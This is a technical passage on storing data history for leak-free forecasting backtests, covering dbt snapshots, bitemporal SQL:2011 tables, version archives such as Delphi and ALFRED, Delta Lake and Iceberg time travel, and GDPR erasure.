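Few teams now need to write this procedure themselves. dbt, a widely used tool for transforming data inside a warehouse, has a *snapshot* command that builds a type 2 table from a source table whose rows other software overwrites. According to dbt Labs' *Add snapshots to your DAG*, the first run copies the table and adds columns for the start and end of each version. Every later run compares the source with the copy, fills in the end time for the old version of each changed row, and inserts the new version.

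The snapshot command records the source's state only when it runs. dbt Labs' *How often should I run the snapshot command?* recommends an interval between an hour and a day. If the command runs each midnight, an order might be pending on Monday night, ship at 9:00 on Tuesday and reach the customer at 17:00. The next midnight run would record the status as "delivered", and nothing in the snapshot table would show that a stage between "pending" and "delivered" was missed. Running the command more often makes such gaps rarer, but dbt Labs warns that nobody can rebuild a snapshot later. A missed version can be recovered only if the source system kept its own log.

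The dates in the table depend on how dbt detects changes. With its *check* strategy, dbt compares the values of chosen columns and, by default, stamps new versions with the time of the run. With the *timestamp* strategy, which dbt Labs recommends, dbt detects changes using a column where the source system records when each row last changed, and copies that time into the snapshot. In an example from the documentation, an order changes at 11:05 and the snapshot picks up the change at 11:30. The new version starts at 11:05, and 11:30 appears nowhere in the table.

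The recommended strategy can therefore leak future information into a backtest. In the invented example, the row for "delivered" starts at 17:00 on Tuesday, although the warehouse did not have that row until midnight. A backtest set at 18:00 would read a status that the live system could not have had until six hours later. If the nightly job had failed for a week, the error would have been about a week. The check strategy avoids this leak, but it dates the delivery seven hours late, which matters to someone studying how long deliveries take.

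Deleted rows need a separate decision because dbt ignores them by default. A customer removed from the sales system then stays current in the snapshot indefinitely. One alternative setting closes the customer's last row, and another adds a new row that marks the deletion.

### A change that reaches the warehouse late

Hourly snapshots would shrink these errors, but they cannot help when people enter a change days after it happened. Suppose customer C7 switched from retail to wholesale on 1 March 2026, but the warehouse received the change on 10 March. Until then, its only row for C7 had surrogate key 101 and the segment Retail. On 10 March, the loading program closes that row and adds row 102 with the segment Wholesale. Someone has to decide whether the boundary between the two rows should be 1 March or 10 March.

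If the warehouse uses the *effective date*, when the change happened, the table becomes:

| Surrogate key | Customer | Segment | row_start | row_end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | C7 | Retail | 2024-06-01 | 2026-03-01 |
| 102 | C7 | Wholesale | 2026-03-01 | 9999-12-31 |

If it uses the *load date*, when the news arrived, the boundary moves by nine days:

| Surrogate key | Customer | Segment | row_start | row_end |
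|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | C7 | Retail | 2024-06-01 | 2026-03-10 |
| 102 | C7 | Wholesale | 2026-03-10 | 9999-12-31 |

With effective dates, the query for 5 March returns Wholesale. C7 was a wholesale customer by then, but nobody using the warehouse knew it yet. If wholesale customers place larger orders, a backtest set on that day will forecast larger orders from C7 five days before the live model could have.

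With load dates, the same query returns Retail, which is what the live model would have read. But the customer's history is now wrong. Any large orders that C7 placed between 1 and 9 March look like a surge from a retail customer, and a model trained on them later in the year will learn from nine days of mislabelled data.

Kimball uses effective dates, so a row starts when the change took effect. For changes that arrive late, Kimball Group says to insert the new row and then restate the facts that belong to it. An order that C7 placed on 4 March would therefore have its key changed from row 101 to row 102. After that, the fact table no longer shows what the warehouse knew at the time either. Such delays are common in some industries. Packt's *Dealing with Retroactive Changes*, a textbook passage on healthcare, mentions data that reaches the warehouse weeks or months late.

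The start and end dates of a type 2 row can hold valid time or transaction time, but not both. On 5 March, C7 was in the Wholesale segment, but the warehouse had it in Retail. A table with one time axis can return only one of these segments for that date.

Corrections cause the same loss even when the original entries were on time. In TDAN's *The Case Against Slowly-Changing Dimensions, Part One*, Tom Johnston, a data architect whose company sells software for tables with two time axes, follows one product's price in a type 2 table. The table shows a rise from $4.25 to $4.49 on 1 May 2015. On 2 July, someone discovers that the rise took effect on 27 April and replaces the row. The table now has the correct dates for each price, but it no longer shows that until July it listed $4.25 for the last four days of April. A manager who reruns an old report gets different figures and cannot recover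 the originals.

One obvious remedy is to keep the old row and give every row a second date, the day someone inserted it. Johnston shows that this works for simple corrections if the query takes, for each effective date, the version with the latest insertion date on or before the day in question. It fails if the company later learns that the rise to $4.25 never happened, because an insertion date doesn't show when the company stopped believing an entry. Deleting the row would erase what the table used to show, and keeping it would leave a false price in force.

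## Tables that record both when a fact held and when it was known

To withdraw the false price but keep a record of it, the company needs a second end date, the day it stopped believing the entry. A *bitemporal table* provides this by giving each row a valid-time period and a separate transaction-time period. Ending a row's transaction-time period withdraws the row, and the table still shows what it used to contain.

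Most of the theory comes from research on temporal databases that Richard Snodgrass, a computer scientist at the University of Arizona, helped to lead. His book *Developing Time-Oriented Database Applications in SQL* describes how programmers usually discover that they need to record when each fact was known. They have already added two date columns for valid time, the period when a fact held, which broke their keys and complicated every query. Then users complain that two copies of the same end-of-year report contain different numbers.

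Snodgrass proposed adding time to SQL, the standard database language, in 1992. The standards committees gave up on a first attempt in 2001 and adopted a different design in the 2011 edition, SQL:2011.

### The definition in SQL:2011

SQL:2011 has a separate feature for each kind of time. An *application-time period* is a pair of columns in which users enter the dates when a fact held. A *system-versioned table* keeps old versions of its rows and records when each was current. A University of Arizona page on the standard equates the first with valid time and the second with transaction time.

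JUXT, which makes the bitemporal database XTDB, lists "effective", "actual", "stated" and "event" time as synonyms for valid time, and "posting", "record", "logged", "assertion" and "ingestion" time as synonyms for transaction time.

A table that uses both features is bitemporal. The definition below follows the syntax in *Survey of SQL:2011 Temporal Features* (Jungwirth, 2019). Jungwirth wrote the survey while working on temporal features for the open-source database PostgreSQL.

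```sql
CREATE TABLE customer_segment (
  customer_id VARCHAR(10) NOT NULL,
  segment     VARCHAR(20) NOT NULL,
  valid_from  DATE NOT NULL,
  valid_to    DATE NOT NULL,
  tx_from     TIMESTAMP(6) GENERATED ALWAYS AS ROW START,
  tx_to       TIMESTAMP(6) GENERATED ALWAYS AS ROW END,
  PERIOD FOR valid_time (valid_from, valid_to),
  PERIOD FOR SYSTEM_TIME (tx_from, tx_to),
  PRIMARY KEY (customer_id, valid_time WITHOUT OVERLAPS)
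) WITH SYSTEM VERSIONING;
```

GENERATED ALWAYS makes the database fill in the two transaction times itself. WITHOUT OVERLAPS allows several current rows for one customer as long as their valid periods do not overlap.

### Customer C7 after a second correction

In the last section, the warehouse learned on 10 March 2026 that customer C7 had switched from retail to wholesale on 1 March. Suppose that on 5 April the sales system reports an earlier date for the switch, 15 February. Only the two weeks from 15 February to 1 March need to change, and SQL:2011 has a clause for changing part of a period:

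```sql
UPDATE customer_segment
  FOR PORTION OF valid_time
  FROM DATE '2026-02-15' TO DATE '2026-03-01'
SET    segment = 'Wholesale'
WHERE  customer_id = 'C7';
```

If the warehouse first recorded C7 on 1 June 2024, the day C7 became a customer, the table now has five rows for C7. Both periods are half-open.

| Row | Segment | valid_from | valid_to | tx_from | tx_to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retail | 2024-06-01 | 9999-12-31 | 2024-06-01 | 2026-03-10 |
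| 2 | Retail | 2024-06-01 | 2026-03-01 | 2026-03-10 | 2026-04-05 |
| 3 | Wholesale | 2026-03-01 | 9999-12-31 | 2026-03-10 | 9999-12-31 |
| 4 | Retail | 2024-06-01 | 2026-02-15 | 2026-04-05 | 9999-12-31 |
| 5 | Wholesale | 2026-02-15 | 2026-03-01 | 2026-04-05 | 9999-12-31 |

Until 10 March the warehouse held only row 1, which listed C7 as a retail customer with no end date. On that day the database ended row 1's transaction time and inserted rows 2 and 3, one for each segment. On 5 April it ended row 2's transaction time and split that row's valid period between rows 4 and 5. Row 3 stayed current because C7's segment from 1 March onwards had not changed.

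This query reads C7's segment on 20 February as the warehouse knew it on 20 March:

```sql
SELECT segment
FROM   customer_segment
       FOR SYSTEM_TIME AS OF TIMESTAMP '2026-03-20 00:00:00'
WHERE  customer_id = 'C7'
  AND  valid_from <= DATE '2026-02-20'
  AND  valid_to   >  DATE '2026-02-20';
```

Rows 2 and 3 were current on 20 March. Of these, only row 2 covers 20 February, so the query returns Retail. Without the FOR SYSTEM_TIME line, the query reads the rows that are current today, which are 3, 4 and 5. Of these, row 5 covers 20 February, so the query returns Wholesale.

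The same table removes the need to choose between effective dates and load dates, because it records both. For 5 March, it returns Retail when queried for what was known that day and Wholesale when queried for what is known now. A backtest can use the first value as an input, and someone studying C7's buying habits can use the second.

Three details of these queries can mislead a forecaster:

- A query that omits the as-of line runs without an error and returns today's knowledge, so it has the same unsafe default as FRED.
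- The standard does not cut off the stored end times to match the dates in a query, as Jungwirth points out. If the query above also selected tx_to, it would return 5 April, which reveals on 20 March that a correction is coming. A backtest should leave that column out of a model's inputs.
- C7's current wholesale status is spread over rows 3 and 5, so anyone who takes the start of row 3 as the date of the switch will be two weeks out. Snodgrass suggested merging adjacent rows with the same values, which he calls *coalescing*, but Jungwirth notes that SQL:2011 doesn't mention it. Queries about start dates have to do the merging themselves.

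### The two axes as a picture

Snodgrass, in *A Case Study of Temporal Data*, draws a bitemporal table as a chart with transaction time running to the right and valid time running upwards. Each row of the table is a rectangle. For C7, the chart looks like this, with row numbers in brackets:

| Valid time ↑ / Transaction time → | 1 June 2024 to 9 March 2026 | 10 March to 4 April 2026 | From 5 April 2026 |
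|---|---|---|---|
| **From 1 March 2026** | Retail (1) | Wholesale (3) | Wholesale (3) |
| **15 to 28 February 2026** | Retail (1) | Retail (2) | Wholesale (5) |
| **1 June 2024 to 14 February 2026** | Retail (1) | Retail (2) | Retail (4) |

Each column of the chart shows C7's whole history as the warehouse held it at one time, which for economic data is a vintage. Each row shows the successive values the warehouse held for one date, which for economic data is the revision history. The as-of query's two dates, 20 February and 20 March, pick out a single cell in the middle of the chart.

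Valid time can also be in the future. A customer who has signed a contract to become a wholesaler next January can have a row whose valid time starts in January and whose transaction time starts now. A backtest may use this row from the day it was entered.

Snodgrass's own example follows the ownership of a Boston apartment through a month of purchases and corrections. It ends with a query that lists all retroactive changes by selecting rows whose valid time starts before their transaction time. A company could use this query to measure how late its information usually arrives. For C7, row 3 arrived nine days after the date it describes, and row 5 arrived 49 days after.

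But the query also selects rows 2 and 4, which are only the remainders of older retail periods, and it would put row 4's delay at almost two years. Snodgrass's results have the same problem, since two of the seven rows are remainders of changes that the company entered on the day they happened. Anyone measuring delays should therefore first remove rows that repeat what the table already contained for those dates.

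### Rules that keep the table sound

These answers are reliable only while old rows stay as they were. Snodgrass allows only two physical changes to a table with transaction time: inserting a row and ending a current row's transaction time at the present moment. So a correction never edits the segment or the valid dates in an existing row. To withdraw the price rise that never happened, the company ends the false row's transaction time and inserts rows for the price that applied.

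Valid periods for the same customer also must not overlap within any one state of the table. Rows 2 and 5 both cover 20 February, but they were never current together, so they don't conflict. The WITHOUT OVERLAPS key only has to check the current rows, because every earlier state passed the same check when it was current and nobody can change it afterwards. The key does not prevent gaps, so a customer may have no segment for a week if someone enters the dates wrongly.

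The database has to set transaction times because a user who could write them could also backdate a correction. If a clerk entered row 5 with a tx_from of 15 February, every later backtest would use information the company did not have until April, and nothing in the row would show the mistake.

Without built-in support, programmers have to write all of this by hand. Snodgrass counts five statements and 31 lines of ordinary SQL for a simple change of ownership, and about 60 lines in the worst case. Tables that store only start times are easier to write to, but every query then has to work out when each version ended. JUXT considers this alternative but prefers four columns because they make reading simpler and faster.

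Jungwirth found that MariaDB, an open-source database, lets users save space by dropping the oldest part of a table's history or excluding chosen columns from versioning. Excluded columns behave like the type 1 columns in the last section. MariaDB also accepts an as-of date on a *view*, a stored query that can combine several tables, even when some of those tables keep no history. The unversioned tables contain only current values, so a query as of March may combine March values with today's.

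### Old facts with new transaction times

A bulk load or a migration can make a correct bitemporal table useless for backtests of earlier dates. Suppose the company moves to a new database on 1 June 2026 and copies only C7's current rows (3, 4 and 5). The new database marks them all as recorded on 1 June. The correct valid dates survive, but the query for 20 March now returns nothing, and no record remains that the warehouse first dated the switch to 1 March.

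An empty result at least shows that something is wrong. A programmer might get the query to return rows again by copying valid_from into tx_from, which assumes that the company learned each fact when it happened. The table would then return Wholesale for 20 February as known on 20 February, even though the company first heard of any switch on 10 March and learned the right date on 5 April. The history would look complete but contain the leak that the table is meant to prevent.

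A migration should instead copy all five rows with their original transaction times. Alibaba Cloud describes a version of PostgreSQL it sells that lets users load history from an older system with its original timestamps. This is an exception to the rule that only the database sets transaction time, so the company migrating its data should allow it only during the migration. If the old system never recorded transaction times, the history should start on the day of the load.

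Routine jobs can have a milder form of this effect. Some loading programs delete and reinsert every row each night, whether or not it has changed. As-of queries still work, but the current version of each row has a start time of the previous night. To find out when the company first held a value, someone has to trace it back through the identical earlier versions.

### When to add availability time

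Even original transaction times cannot show when a figure became available to outsiders. Suppose a firm starts forecasting US growth on 30 November 2026 and loads both published estimates for the third quarter, 3.4% and then 4.3%. If the table's key is the quarter alone, the database rejects the second figure because the quarter already has a current value. If the firm enters the second figure as a correction, the table shows that 3.4% was current for a few seconds on 30 November. In both cases, a query for what the table held on 10 November returns nothing, although 3.4% had been public since 29 October.

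The firm needs a third kind of time, in a column that holds each figure's publication time:

| Growth rate | Valid time | available_at | Transaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | July–September 2026 | 2026-10-29 12:30 UTC | from 30 November 2026 |
| 4.3% | July–September 2026 | 2026-11-25 13:30 UTC | from 30 November 2026 |

The new column has to be part of the key, so that both estimates can be current at once. For any forecast date, the backtest discards the rows published later and takes the newest of the rest:

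```sql
SELECT growth_rate
FROM   gdp_estimate
WHERE  quarter = '2026Q3'
  AND  available_at <= TIMESTAMP '2026-11-10 09:00:00+00:00'
ORDER BY available_at DESC
FETCH FIRST 1 ROW ONLY;
```

This returns 3.4%. Transaction time is still worth keeping because it shows which figures the firm's own model could read on a given day. It also records any corrections to the publication times, which people can get wrong because available_at is an ordinary column.

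C7's segment doesn't need the third column. The forecasting model reads segments only from the warehouse, so each change becomes available to the model when the warehouse records it. The firm needs the column when a publisher releases data before the firm loads them, or when the firm loads several past versions at once. A *feature store*, a database that supplies inputs to machine-learning models, has the same problem after a bulk load if it filters by row creation time.

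The PostgreSQL wiki's *Temporal Extensions* describes a similar idea called *tri-temporal*. The third time covers facts that were officially recognised before anyone updated the database.

### Clocks and time zones

Publication times usually come from the publisher's clock, and transaction times from the database's. BEA released both growth estimates at 8:30 a.m. Washington time, which was 12:30 UTC on 29 October but 13:30 UTC on 25 November because daylight saving time ended in between. If a program drops the time zone and the database reads 8:30 as UTC, the first estimate is recorded as available four hours too early and the second five hours too early.

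Checking that available_at is never later than tx_from catches some of these errors, because no figure can enter the database before it is available. A row fails this check because of a wrong clock, time zone or publication date. The check would miss the error in the GDP example because that error moves available_at earlier.

Transaction times can be slightly earlier than the moment a row became readable. In Alibaba Cloud's version, a new row gets the time when the first statement of its transaction ran, but other users can't read the row until the transaction has finished. If a nightly load starts at 23:50 and finishes at 00:40, an as-of query for midnight will return rows that no model could have read then. A backtest that needs precise times should move its cut-off back by the longest loading time, much as Alfalah did to allow for the time traders need to act.

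Databases also mark current rows with different placeholder dates. Snodgrass's example uses 31 December 9999 for a transaction time that has not ended. In Jungwirth's tests, IBM's Db2 used 30 December 9999 and MariaDB used 18 January 2038. A query that finds current rows by matching one exact date may therefore return nothing after a move to another database. Testing whether tx_to is in the future works with all of these dates.

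### What current databases support

No system that Jungwirth tested in 2019 supported the whole standard. Db2 came closest, with both kinds of time and keys that prevent overlaps. MariaDB had added transaction time in 2018 and valid time in 2019, and allowed both in one table, but did not yet accept keys with WITHOUT OVERLAPS. Oracle's database had valid-time periods and its own method of tracking history. None of the three accepted the standard's operators for comparing periods, so queries that compare dates directly, like those above, are easier to move between systems.

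Microsoft's SQL Server has had system-versioned tables since its 2016 release and moves old row versions to a separate history table. The example in DBTA's *Temporal Tables in SQL Server 2016* names the two generated columns valid_from and valid_to, although they contain transaction time. An analyst who relies on those names would mistake the date someone entered a salary for the date it took effect. To record valid time as well, the designer has to add ordinary date columns and write the code that splits periods.

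JUXT offers XTDB as an easier way to use the bitemporal tables of SQL:2011. The company thinks such tables remain uncommon partly because database vendors find them hard to add to existing products and partly because developers do not foresee needing them.

PostgreSQL supports only part of valid time. Version 18, released in September 2025, added keys with WITHOUT OVERLAPS. It also added foreign keys that require a matching row in another table for every moment of a period, so a contract, for example, cannot outlast the record of its customer. PostgreSQL still lacks transaction time, which the version 19 documentation suggests imitating with extensions or with triggers, small programs that run whenever a row changes. One extension, PGXN's *temporal tables*, adds transaction time but not valid time. Another, which the PostgreSQL wiki lists as covering both, has had very little recent development.

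Version 19 was also meant to include the FOR PORTION OF clause that made C7's second correction short. PostgreSQL (2026) removed it in the fourth test version, on 24 September, and the finished release, announced on 19 November, does not have it (PostgreSQL, 2026).

The reason was that the clause could silently lose a correction. *Getting Ready for PostgreSQL 19* (2026) reproduces the fault with a racing driver's contract, stored as one row for 2007 to 2013. One user changes the team for 2007 to 2010. Before that change is final, a second user tries to change the team for 2011 and has to wait. When the first user finishes, the row the second user was waiting for covers only 2007 to 2010 and no longer matches. A new row covers 2010 to 2013, but the second user's command cannot see it because it did not exist when the command began. PostgreSQL reports zero rows updated, without an error, and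 the second correction is lost.

The fault occurs at PostgreSQL's default setting for simultaneous transactions. Users could avoid it by first locking the affected rows with a separate query, and PostgreSQL's *FOR PORTION OF code review* notes that this also works in MariaDB. Peter Eisentraut, the PostgreSQL developer who withdrew the clause, was not convinced by a feature with that limitation. He also removed it from the development version, so it is not currently in version 20 either. His blog post about all the features withdrawn from version 19, *The reverts will continue until morale improves* (Eisentraut, 2026), says he expected many of them to return before long, but not which ones.

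## Append-only stores, snapshots and version archives

A team whose database lacks transaction time can still keep a full history in an *append-only store*, which accepts new versions and never alters old ones. The team can log every change and recompute past states from the log, save dated copies of the whole data set, or add a row only when a value changes. All three methods support as-of queries, but they need very different amounts of space and lose different information when something goes wrong.

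### Event logs and full snapshots

An *event log* lists changes in the order in which the system recorded them. For customer C7, whose switch from retail to wholesale the warehouse first dated to 1 March 2026 and then to 15 February, the log has three entries:

| Recorded on | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2024 | C7 becomes a customer in the Retail segment |
| 10 March 2026 | C7 moves to Wholesale with effect from 1 March |
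| 5 April 2026 | The date of that move changes to 15 February |

To reconstruct the warehouse's data as it stood on 20 March, a program starts with an empty table and applies only the first two events, which gives rows 2 and 3 of the bitemporal table. The log also makes it easier to measure how late information arrives, because the correction of 5 April is one entry, with no remainder rows to filter out.

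Replaying a long log is slow, so most systems periodically save the computed state as a *checkpoint* and replay only the events after it. A bigger risk is that changing the program that interprets the events can change the past states it reconstructs. I/B/E/S lost old recommendations in a similar way when clerks edited its lookup table.

A *full snapshot* avoids this risk because it stores the result. The as-of query opens the newest file dated on or before the forecast date and needs no interpretation. But the files repeat every unchanged value and, like dbt's snapshots, miss values that existed only between runs.

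### How Delphi stores only the changes

Delphi's software for epidemiologists includes a structure called `epi_archive`, which stores one row for each combination of place, valid date and version. The version is the date on which that value became available. These are the first rows of its doctors' visits example, all for California on 1 June 2020:

| Version | Visits for COVID-like illness, % |
|---|---|
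| 2 June 2020 | no value |
| 6 June 2020 | 2.1401 |
| 8 June 2020 | 2.1404 |
| 9 June 2020 | 2.1144 |
| 10 June 2020 | 2.1337 |

There is no row for 7 June because the value was the same as the day before. The software carries the last version forward until a new one arrives, so a query as of 7 June returns 2.1401. In general, the value for place p and valid date v as known on date t is

x(p, v, s), where s is the latest version of (p, v) with s ≤ t.

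If no such version exists, nobody had the value yet. Delphi's function for this query is `epix_as_of`, but the same rule works in ordinary SQL:

```sql
SELECT geo_value, time_value, percent_cli
FROM  (SELECT d.*,
              ROW_NUMBER() OVER (PARTITION BY geo_value, time_value
                                 ORDER BY version DESC) AS n
       FROM   doctor_visits d
       WHERE  version <= DATE '2021-06-01') AS known
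WHERE  n = 1;
```

The query has to filter by date before it ranks versions. If it first picked the newest version of each value and then discarded versions from after 1 June 2021, it would drop every value that Delphi revised after that date instead of returning the earlier version.

In CMU Delphi's published example, the snapshot for 1 June 2021 has 1,460 rows, one for each of four states on each of 365 days. The last row for each state describes 31 May, but the last row with a value describes 29 May. A program that calculates the data's age from the newest date in the table would get one day instead of three.

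The whole archive covers 548 days, from 1 June 2020 to 30 November 2021, with versions from the day after each. A full snapshot on the first day would have four rows, one on the second day eight, and so on. Daily snapshots would therefore need

4 × (1 + 2 + … + 548) = 4 × 548 × 549 / 2 = 601,704 rows.

The archive has 119,316 rows, about a fifth as many as daily snapshots would need, even though this series changes unusually often. The advantage grows with time because the number of rows in daily snapshots rises with the square of the number of days. The archive gains a roughly constant number of rows each day, because Delphi stops revising a value after about ten weeks. After ten years at the same rate, the snapshots would need about 27 million rows and the archive about 800,000.

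The saving is larger for values that seldom change. Delphi's *Removing redundant update data to save space* applies the method to COVID-19 case rates for the same states and dates. Removing the rows that repeated the previous version cut the table from 129,638 rows to 9,382, leaving about four versions per value.

However, an archive of changes does not show whether anyone checked a value that has no new version. If the download fails for a week, the last version carries forward and the archive looks normal. Delphi warns that carrying values forward may be inappropriate when a source misses an expected update. The archive has a field for the last date up to which its versions are complete, which can mark a gap at the end but not one in the middle. A team can cover both by keeping a small separate log of the time and outcome of every download, including any that found nothing new.

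The newest version may not be final, because a publisher can replace a faulty file later the same day under the same date. Delphi's *epix_as_of* lets users mark recent versions that might still be replaced, and warns that queries on them may not be reproducible. A strictly append-only store would save the replacement as a separate version, labelled with the time as well as the date.

### The two American archives of economic data

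Vintages that nobody saved are hard to rebuild. The economists Croushore and Stark built their data set, which the Philadelphia Fed publishes, as a series of full snapshots dated the 15th of the middle month of each quarter. They chose that date because participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters forecast at about that time. Student interns typed in most of the numbers from old publications. To catch typing errors, the researchers checked in a large sample of vintages that the components of output added up to the total. For variables without such a sum, they plotted growth rates and looked for implausible jumps.

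Quarterly snapshots can miss an official figure. A snapshot of 15 November 2026 contains BEA's first estimate of third-quarter growth, 3.4%. The second estimate was 4.3%, and BEA should have published a third by the next snapshot, on 15 February 2027. If the third estimate differs from the second, no mid-quarter snapshot will contain the 4.3% estimate, although it was the official figure for weeks. The Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* partly fills this gap with separate files of the first, second and third releases for selected variables. The bank now updates the data at the end of each month and still asks the public for old data it is missing.

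ALFRED, the St. Louis Fed's archive, stores changes to its data. *Economic Data as Snapshots in Time* (Stierholz, 2005) describes how the bank built it. Staff had saved a copy of FRED every Friday since December 1996, and these copies supplied most of the first vintages. For 25 series, staff also collected earlier values and release dates, which an intern entered by hand. Almost every library had thrown out the oldest press releases, and even the issuing agencies and the Library of Congress had not kept them. Electronic files were often harder to find than paper, because agencies short of disk space had replaced each file with the next.

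The database follows the two-period design in Snodgrass's book. The first estimate of employment in March 2005, for example, was current from 1 April until the next release on 6 May. Stierholz reports that including the history doubled the number of data points in FRED, from 1.1 million to 2.2 million.

Dating each change individually also preserves short-lived mistakes. The FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED do for you?* mentions a 300% spike in the Economic Policy Uncertainty Index on Wednesday, 6 January 2021, an error that the publisher corrected the next day. A copy saved each Friday would have missed the error, but a backtest needs the erroneous value to reproduce what a live model would have forecast that Wednesday.

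Several of ALFRED's conventions can catch out someone who loads its data into another system:

- Its periods include both end dates, according to FRED, while most bitemporal tables exclude the end. The first estimate for March 2005 therefore ends on 5 May in ALFRED's convention and on 6 May in a half-open table. A query that expects half-open periods will find no value for 5 May unless the loading program has added a day.
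- Vintages usually begin only when the St. Louis Fed adds a series to FRED, as the FRED Blog (2021) points out. The earliest vintage of an old figure may therefore be a revised value published decades after the first one.
- The list of vintage dates leaves out releases in which the data did not change, as SAS's *Vintage Dates for Each Series ID* explains. It can't serve as a complete calendar of releases.
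- Users can request complete vintages, only the new and revised values in each, or only first releases, options that HexDocs' *Fred.Series* lists. A series of first releases is not a vintage. On any real date, a forecaster saw a first release for the latest month and revised values for most earlier ones.

Delphi's archives also start later than the dates they cover. Its data on emergency department visits go back to October 2022, but Delphi's *V3/V4 to V5 Migration Guide* gives 18 April 2024 as their earliest publication date, so nobody can use this archive for an honest backtest of the winter of 2022–23.

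### Time travel and the clean-up that ends it

Companies often keep forecasting data as many separate files in cloud storage. A *table format*, such as Delta Lake or Apache Iceberg, is a set of rules that lets programs treat those files as one table. Both formats keep earlier versions of the table for a while and allow as-of queries on them, which vendors call *time travel*:

```sql
SELECT * FROM sales TIMESTAMP AS OF '2026-03-20';
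```

Delta Lake reconstructs past versions of a table from a log that records which files were added and removed, rather than changes to individual values. In an example from Databricks' *Work with table history*, version 0 of a table adds a file with two people in it, and version 1 adds a second file with one more. Version 2 merges both into a third file to speed up reading and marks the first two as removed. To answer a query for version 1, Delta Lake reads the log up to that version and opens the first two files, which works only while they still exist. The VACUUM command deletes files that the current version no longer uses once they reach a certain age.

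The default age limits, from Delta Lake's *table properties* and Apache Iceberg's *Configuration*, are short:

| Table format | What the clean-up removes | Default limit |
|---|---|---|
| Delta Lake | Data files that the current version no longer uses | After 1 week |
| Delta Lake | Log entries | After 30 days |
| Iceberg | Snapshots on the main branch | After 5 days, but keeps at least 1 |
| Iceberg | Named tags and other branches | Never |

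A week of history is enough to undo a mistaken deletion, but a backtest usually needs years. Databricks, which sells a data platform built around Delta Lake, advises customers not to rely on table history for long-term archiving. Recent versions of its software block time-travel queries that go back further than the retention limit for data files, so with the default settings the 30-day log includes versions that users can't query.

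A team may lose this history even if it never runs a clean-up itself. In *Managed Delta table*, a post on the company's forum, vidya_kothavale reported an error when requesting version 25 of a table. The user had never run VACUUM by hand, but the audit log showed that an automated account had.

Iceberg keeps snapshots until somebody expires them, and its five-day limit has no effect until then. But vendors recommend expiring them regularly, because old snapshots take up space. Cloudera's *Expire snapshots feature* gives one possible schedule, which keeps daily snapshots for 30 days, weekly ones for a year and monthly ones after that. Under that schedule, a backtest of a date three years ago would have to use inputs up to a month older than the ones the live model had.

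The simplest remedy is to raise the retention limits. In Delta Lake, this means raising the limits for both log entries and data files, since a past version needs both. Keeping more files increases the company's storage costs. With Iceberg, a team can also tag the snapshot used for each forecast. Apache Iceberg's *Branching and Tagging* explains that tags have their own retention rules, so a tagged snapshot remains when the snapshots around it expire.

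Storing versions as ordinary rows, as Delphi does, protects them better because the history is then part of the current table. The clean-up can merge files and delete the old ones without losing any history. Delta Lake has a setting that blocks updates and deletions of rows in such a table, but it is off by default.

Dates stored in ordinary rows also survive a move to another system, but the dates used for time travel may not. Unless a team has switched on a newer feature, Delta Lake dates each version by the modification time of its log file. Databricks warns that copying the file can change this time. A query for 20 March could then return the wrong version or none.

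### Deleted records and new column names

A full snapshot omits a deleted record, but an archive of changes, like a type 2 table, needs a dated entry for the deletion. Delphi tells users to record the deletion as a revision to a special state, using an empty value or a flag in an extra column. The flag is safer because an empty value can also mean that nobody has published a figure yet, as with California's first row above. Systems with end dates can close the row instead, as Esri describes for mapping software in *The archive process*.

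Sources rarely report deletions, so the loading program usually has to compare each complete download with the archive's current state and write a deletion marker for every key missing from the download. It should stop and alert someone if an unusual number are missing. Otherwise, if a download breaks off halfway, the program will mark half the table as deleted.

Changes to a table's layout can do as much damage as changes to its values. Delphi replaced its data service in 2026, and the old one stopped receiving new data on 22 September, according to Delphi's *NEWS*. The new service renamed the valid-time column from `time_value` to `reference_time` and the publication-date column from `issue` to `report_time`. The columns for standard error and sample size have no fixed replacement. A program that looks for the old names will fail, but the failure will be easy to notice.

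The two services also label weeks differently, which is easier to miss. In the examples in Delphi's migration guide, the old service dates a national flu figure of 2.02% to 6 October 2024, the Sunday on which that week began, while the new one dates it to 12 October, the Saturday on which it ended. A team that appends the new data to its old archive without converting the dates will have two entries for the same week.

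Publication dates differ too, and the old convention could cause temporal leakage. For emergency visits for flu in Pennsylvania in the week from 29 September 2024, the first version is dated Sunday 3 November in the old service and Friday 8 November in the new one. These are probably the same release, which the old service dated only to the week. If so, a backtest set on 5 November that used the old date would have included the figure three days before it was public. Since September 2026, the new service has recorded publication times to the second, in UTC.

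In another of the guide's examples, a query to the old service for data as of 1 January 2025 returned rows with an issue date of 13 September 2026. The guide doesn't explain why, and the printed output leaves out the values, so it's unclear whether the rows held later revisions or only had the wrong date. A pipeline should check that no returned row has an issue date after the requested date, which would catch either problem.

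The team can repair such problems if it keeps every download in its original form, with the time of the download and the name of the service. A separate program can then convert all the files to one layout, and the team can correct that program and run it again. The team also needs a history of names. Series and their sources can change their names, so FRED attaches real-time periods to both.

### When the law requires erasure

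Unlike national statistics, personal data can be subject to valid erasure requests, which a store that never deletes anything cannot comply with. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, in many circumstances, to have a company erase their personal data. It makes exceptions, including one for some scientific and statistical work that erasure would seriously impair, but a company cannot assume that its sales forecasts qualify.

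Deleting a customer's record from the current version of a Delta Lake table leaves it in older versions until VACUUM deletes the old files. Some tables only mark a row as deleted and leave it in its file, so someone must force the software to rewrite the file before VACUUM can remove the row. A short retention period shortens the delay, but a company that raises the limit to five years for backtests also keeps deleted customers' records readable for that long. Microsoft's *Automatic row deletion with auto time-to-live* describes a feature that deletes rows after a set time. It refers users with a deletion deadline to the time-travel settings as well, because the two delays add up.

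Physical erasure removes records from past information sets, which otherwise never lose any, and so can change the results of a backtest. Suppose that C7 is a sole trader who closes her account and has her data erased in September 2026. A rerun of the forecast of 20 March 2026 will then lack her orders and give a different answer from the original. The loss is also unlikely to be random. If customers who leave request erasure more often than those who stay, models will be tested on a history with survivorship bias, in which customers look more loyal than they were.

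Companies use several methods to limit the damage:

- They can keep names and addresses in a separate table that allows deletion, and store the history under a random number. Deleting the link leaves every forecast reproducible. But a detailed order history may still identify someone, in which case it remains personal data and has to go too.
- They can encrypt each person's records with a separate key and destroy the key on request. This also reaches backups and logs that are hard to rewrite, provided no copy of the key survives. The values are as lost to a backtest as if someone had deleted them, though the number of unreadable records still shows how much is missing.
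- They can save the totals that the model used, such as daily sales by region, if no individual can be identified from them. The original forecast then remains reproducible, but nobody can test a new model that needs the individual orders.

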